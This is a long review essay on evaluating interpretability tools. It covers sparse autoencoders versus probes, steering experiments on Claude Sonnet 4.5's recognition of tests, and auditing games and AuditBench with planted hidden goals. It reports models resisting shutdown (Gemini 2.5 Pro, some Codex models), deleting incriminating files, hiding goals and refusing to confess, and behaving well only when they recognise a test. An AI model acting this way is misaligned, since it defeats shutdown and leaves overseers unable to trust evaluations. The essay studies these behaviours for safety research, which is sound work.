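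The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they write that they made significant tactical errors and would have progressed much faster if they had measured their work by downstream tasks instead of reconstruction and sparsity. They had hoped SAEs would provide a readable version of any activation. Six months after Anthropic's first major paper on SAEs, they felt they had learned little about whether this was possible. They had found designs with lower reconstruction error, but they didn't know how low the error had to be, or what a lower error meant for an SAE's usefulness.

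By this account, the team started working on SAEs because the idea was promising, not because of a benchmark, and the metric then shaped what they did with it. Since the team had produced several of the new designs, its judgement is unusually direct evidence that capable researchers can spend their time improving a convenient score without answering their question. But the team made that judgement in hindsight, and nobody knows what it would have found if it had started with harmful requests in early 2024.

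Results on downstream tasks are also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues found it unexpectedly difficult to decide how much their own negative result should change their minds. The SAE may have missed the relevant concepts. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would lose to a linear probe. A single task may also suit one method badly. Smith and colleagues relied on the wider pattern of similar failures in steering, probing and unlearning. They also reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find cases where they beat a simple baseline.

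### Looking for something nobody has named

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, by Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and their co-authors, is the best reply to the negative results, and it accepts most of them. It observes that the tasks where SAEs failed all begin with a known concept, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs or telling a model to be less flattering. MIB's tests, in which SAE features did no better than raw neurons, also began with known concepts.

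Peng and colleagues give two reasons why other methods outperform SAEs at such tasks. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, so a probe on those activations has at least as much information to use. Prompting steers well because developers train models to follow instructions.

SAEs have done better when researchers don't know in advance which concept they are looking for. Suppose an editor wants to know which qualities of a headline attract readers. She can't train a probe without knowing what to probe for, but she can run an SAE on thousands of headlines, find the features that best predict clicks and read their descriptions. The answer might be "surprise", a familiar idea she hadn't thought to test. Similarly, researchers have used SAE-like methods to ask which concepts a model represents after it has written the first line of a poem. Movva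 led the work on headlines, so he has an interest in the distinction between finding unknown concepts and detecting known ones, but the DeepMind team came to much the same view. It credits SAEs with helping to reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that they sometimes plan ahead.

DeepMind's project included both uses. The team already knew that it wanted to detect harmful intent, and a linear probe did this better than the SAE. But the SAE helped the researchers notice something they hadn't known, that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They doubted that they would have noticed this otherwise, except by reading the prompts themselves.

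Methods for discovering faults in datasets should also be compared with baselines, however. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, where the AI's texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe on millions of tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have found the fault without an SAE. They still see a possible advantage for SAEs, because a probe gives a single direction that mixes everything useful for the task, while an SAE splits it into features that a person can inspect one at a time. This could help when a dataset has several faults. To test this, someone could plant several faults in each of twenty datasets, give half of the investigators an SAE and the other half probes and a good search tool, and count how many faults each group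 finds in a day.

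## Do tasks chosen for their bearing on safety give better evidence?

The Google DeepMind interpretability team came to regret how it had judged its sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and in December 2025 it published a procedure for choosing projects more carefully. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team advises researchers to decide which safety problem they want to solve before they look for something to measure.

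### From a goal to a task

The team uses "North Star" for a safety goal such as identifying hidden goals in powerful future AI systems. Nobody can study those systems yet, so researchers choose a proxy task on a current model. For example, they might train the model to have a secret goal and ask people who don't know the goal to find it. They then ask whether success on the task would make them believe they had made progress towards the North Star, and they need a different task if it wouldn't.

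The doctoral student who wants to know why language models flatter their users could try to predict which changes to a prompt will stop a model from praising a bad poem. She might give a new method a 20% chance of being useful for understanding flattery, and expect a useful method to do well on the poem task 60% of the time and a useless one 10% of the time. Success would then raise her estimate to 60%. On the leaderboard for indirect object identification (IOI), a method that is useless for flattery might do well 50% of the time. If a useful one did well there 60% of the time, success would raise her estimate to only 23%.

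A researcher who starts from an available benchmark can easily skip this calculation, because she already has a task and only needs a reason to think it matters. She can still use a benchmark under this procedure if she would learn something about her goal from a good score.

The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. It did so when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, and the model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They needed no access to its activations. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the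 explanation may not hold for every model.

The team is happy for researchers to develop complicated methods if simple ones fail, as long as they compare the two. It thanks several people for making similar points earlier, including Christopher Potts, who worked on AxBench, where prompting steered models better than SAEs did.

The team asks for a stronger justification when a project uses toy models or GPT-2 Small. These models are so unlike the most advanced ones that a researcher can easily spend months on a quirk that occurs nowhere else. Networks compiled from programs and models with planted goals would have to meet the same standard, although the team likes some projects that use models with planted goals because they connect clearly to a safety problem.

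### When Claude noticed the tests

The team's main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in over 80% of the scenarios it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

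Anthropic's researchers tried to find out whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. They looked for directions in its activations that might represent this recognition. To get one, they recorded the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario." If v is the difference and h is the model's activation at some token, steering replaces h with

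h − αv,

where α sets the strength. The researchers did this at every token. They tried four directions from pairs of sentences and ten from SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content".

All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, but for most the rate was between 0% and 5%. Steering with ten randomly chosen SAE features never caused misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour was not simply due to disturbing the model. The researchers then repeated the experiment on two other tests.

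| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

These results are good evidence that the model scored 0% in the first row partly because it recognized the test, which matters to anyone using the score to predict how it will behave in real use. The model had probably also improved in other ways, since steering never made it misbehave more often than Sonnet 4 did on these tests.

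The 8% figure is the highest result from 14 directions, and Anthropic had adjusted the strength of the steering to get the largest effects it could without making the answers incoherent, so the figure is not an estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The steering may also have left some of the model's recognition of tests in place, in which case the true rate could be higher. The directions may instead have combined recognition of tests with something about ethics, so that removing one weakened the other. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the sentence pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, perhaps only because its reasoning had become worse.

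We also don't know why recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. The DeepMind team writes that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic is more cautious and says noticing a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. The first explanation would worry a developer much more, but the steering experiments can't distinguish between the two.

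Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5, had similar doubts about the scores. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. For the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from a set of tests involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that it did not trust these tests to represent real behaviour because the model had often recognised them.

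### Finding a planted flaw

The Sonnet experiments had no answer key because nobody knows how the model would have behaved if it had believed the scenarios were real. Researchers can create an answer key by planting a flaw and asking others to find it.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. Four were triggered by small pictures pasted into a photograph, four by changes of style and four by ordinary objects. For example, the classifier usually labelled an image "bullfrog" if it had a smiley face anywhere in it, and it labelled 30.8% of test images containing a fork as cicadas. An ordinary test set would reveal a flaw like this only if it happened to contain the trigger.

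They first tested 16 methods for highlighting the important parts of an image, using images that already contained a trigger, which a real investigator would not have. Most still struggled to beat a simple edge detector at highlighting the trigger. They then tested nine methods that create new images designed to produce the wrong label. A hundred people looked at the images from each method and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked when the trigger was a change of style. People who saw the images from all nine methods did best, though the difference was not statistically significant.

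This is a better test than asking whether an explanation looks convincing, because the participants could be wrong. But the methods were used to search for causes of a known wrong label, and the participants had a list that included the right answer, both of which made the task much easier. Casper and colleagues add that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than real faults. They are also unsure how much a failure on their benchmark should count against a method.

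### Hidden goals and blinded teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues organised a similar test for language models, called an auditing game. One group trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and not to admit that this was its objective. For instance, the model put chocolate in recipes because it had learned in training that reward models favour this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it.

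The teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data, but they did not all have the same access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes much of the teams' success to samples of the training data, and notes that the team without data access failed. One failure is too little evidence to tell whether the missing data was the reason. The DeepMind team points out that some documents in the data were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful investigations amounted to an elaborate text search. A company auditing its own model would also have the training data, but if a hidden goal developed by accident, there might be no document describing it.

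Human teams can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Marks and several colleagues therefore replaced the teams with AI agents and had them investigate the same model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it, and used two methods to teach the models not to confess.

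Their investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and they counted the investigation as successful if any of the ten was right. The table gives the agent's success rate with some of the tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
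| Chat, and many answers whose first words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries from an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Each uses a second language model to write varied prompts, then shows the agent all the results. In one case, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When a tool made this model write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that use activations helped the agent find it.

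Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four points on models trained with the stronger method against confessing. Someone who had tested only the easiest models would have concluded that the tools were worth using.

SAEs had one notable success, on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight of 16 with an SAE, and 15 of 16 with each of two of the best tools in the table. This model was one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so success on it is weaker evidence than success on a new model would be.

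A tool with a low success rate may still be useful. One tool let the agent have the model continue plain text, but the agent had to write the prompts itself, and in two thirds of the runs it never used the tool. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

### Does success on planted behaviour carry over?

A developer would like to use these tools on a model that nobody has tampered with. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with behaviour that had arisen naturally. In one example, Gemma 3 read a piece of code and misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the original names had probably misled the model.

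They used thousands of investigations like this to set a prediction task. A language model reads a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimates whether the change would make a large difference to the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also use an SAE or one of two other tools that turn activations into descriptions. All three tools had been useful in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions for either model they studied. This held for predictors from three different companies.

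The tools' outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever described a causal link between them. One tool's outputs did so in only 0.6% of the cases where the change did affect the behaviour. This suggests why a tool might help in an auditing game but fail here. An auditor who sees "AI regulation" among a model's features has a useful hint about where to look, while a predictor already has the whole conversation and needs to know which part of it affects the behaviour.

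We can't attribute the failure entirely to the difference between planted and natural behaviour, because the task changed too. The comparison with auditing games is also less clear for SAEs than for the other tools, since SAEs gave little benefit overall in AuditBench. A fairer test would use the same prediction task on planted behaviours. If the tools worked there, it would be much more likely that planting makes behaviour easier to detect.

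Other evidence indicates that the way researchers plant a behaviour affects the results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases about race or gender. Auditors who could only talk to the models did better on those that more readily put their bias into words (correlation 0.79). In AuditBench, the average success rate ranged from 51.3% for one training method to 22.2% for another. A developer who doesn't know which kind of training best imitates a natural flaw can't tell which of these rates to expect on a real model.

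### The next standard test set

Auditing benchmarks may become standard test cases, as IOI is for circuit research. Researchers reused the model from the 2025 game for the first automated audits, and others have begun to reuse AuditBench. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a new method on some of the AuditBench models. Its criteria, set in advance, required a model to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B did. Only seven of the 13 models checked passed.

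The new method worked on all seven, but these were the models with the most obvious behaviours. The other six are a problem for anyone who uses AuditBench as an answer key. If a model rarely does what its description says, an auditor who reports nothing unusual may be right and still get no credit. The comparison with Qwen suggests that the check covered the smaller models that Sheshadri and colleagues released alongside their main Llama 3.3 set. All the Llama models showed their behaviour more often than ordinary Llama, although that is an easier standard to meet.

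A few papers are not enough to show that AuditBench is drawing researchers to auditing, and people were working on hidden goals before it existed. It may influence how researchers test their methods, as the IOI circuit did. The models, the training data and descriptions of all 14 behaviours are also public, so future investigator agents may have been trained on the answers, as Claude had been trained on text about IOI. Organisers could reduce this risk by planting new behaviours for each round and keeping them secret until the round ends.

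### Optimising the wrong part of a good task

Goodhart's law applies to safety tasks as well. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that only flags a model when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test made of such cases but fail on a model that deceives people more carefully. The team proposes to keep asking how the task could diverge from the goal, to test on different data and to change the task when it no longer fits the goal.

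This advice is sensible but easier to follow for some goals than for others. A team that predicts which requests will lead to dangerous advice can test its predictions on new requests, but a team looking for hidden goals in future models may have no way to notice that its planted goals are too easy to find.

The Sonnet case shows how optimisation could go wrong even with a good task. A team that judged steering directions only by how much misbehaviour they caused might choose one that makes the model behave badly whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet work, therefore thinks researchers should not optimise for misbehaviour. They can instead check that the steering reduces the model's awareness of tests, and then see what happens to its behaviour.

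### Discoveries that came before the task

Lindsey also relies less on tasks when deciding what to study. The DeepMind team says his group picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever seems promising until they understand it. They use an objective task mainly at the end, to check what they have found. Another project he supervised began with the question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and went on for a month or two without a definite goal. The researchers had no task until they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They then tested whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to jailbreak.

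This objection is important because the Sonnet work began in the same way. The DeepMind team uses it as an example of a project that proceeds from a safety goal to a proxy task. But according to Lindsey, it started when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. The procedure explains well why the result was valuable, but the researchers didn't use it to produce the result.

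The DeepMind team accepts that curiosity can lead to discoveries that a planned project would miss, but its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They recommend exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could show the idea to be wrong. They think Lindsey's group can be less strict because it has good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover. I find their recommendation more convincing as advice to a new researcher than as a rule for the whole field. The Assistant project would probably have missed a two-week deadline, although the team allows one extension.

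### Control without understanding

Steering changed Sonnet's behaviour even though nobody knew in detail how the model recognised tests. The DeepMind team is comfortable with this and says the work uses a model's internals but is not really interpretability. Further understanding may be unnecessary if the aim is only to change what a model does.

Understanding matters more when someone has to decide what the change means. If the direction represented only the recognition of tests, the 8% is a warning about how the model might behave in deployment. If it also represented something about ethics, part of the 8% is a side effect of the experiment. A better score on the task can't show which is true, but a detailed account of what the direction does in the model might.

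Samuel Marks has suggested which problems need this kind of understanding. If researchers can easily produce and recognise a bad behaviour, he expects ordinary training to fix it at least as well as interpretability would. Interpretability has a better chance when people can't judge an answer without knowing something that the model won't tell them, or when they can't collect the data they need. In one experiment, he and his colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, with no counterexamples to correct it. They then found and removed the concepts related to gender inside the classifier, which left it classifying people by profession rather than gender.

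By this standard, detecting harmful requests was an unpromising task for SAEs, because the DeepMind team had plenty of labelled examples and could train an ordinary probe. Finding a secret is more promising, but Marks also points out that if nobody can check what the model reveals, a false confession looks the same as a true one. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

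The hardest case he describes is a model that behaves perfectly in every test because it is waiting for a real opportunity to do harm. A well-behaved model would give the same answers, so researchers could tell the two apart only by examining their internals. Researchers can plant such a motive in a model and practise finding it, but if they then find nothing in a model they haven't altered, they can't use its behaviour to check that result.
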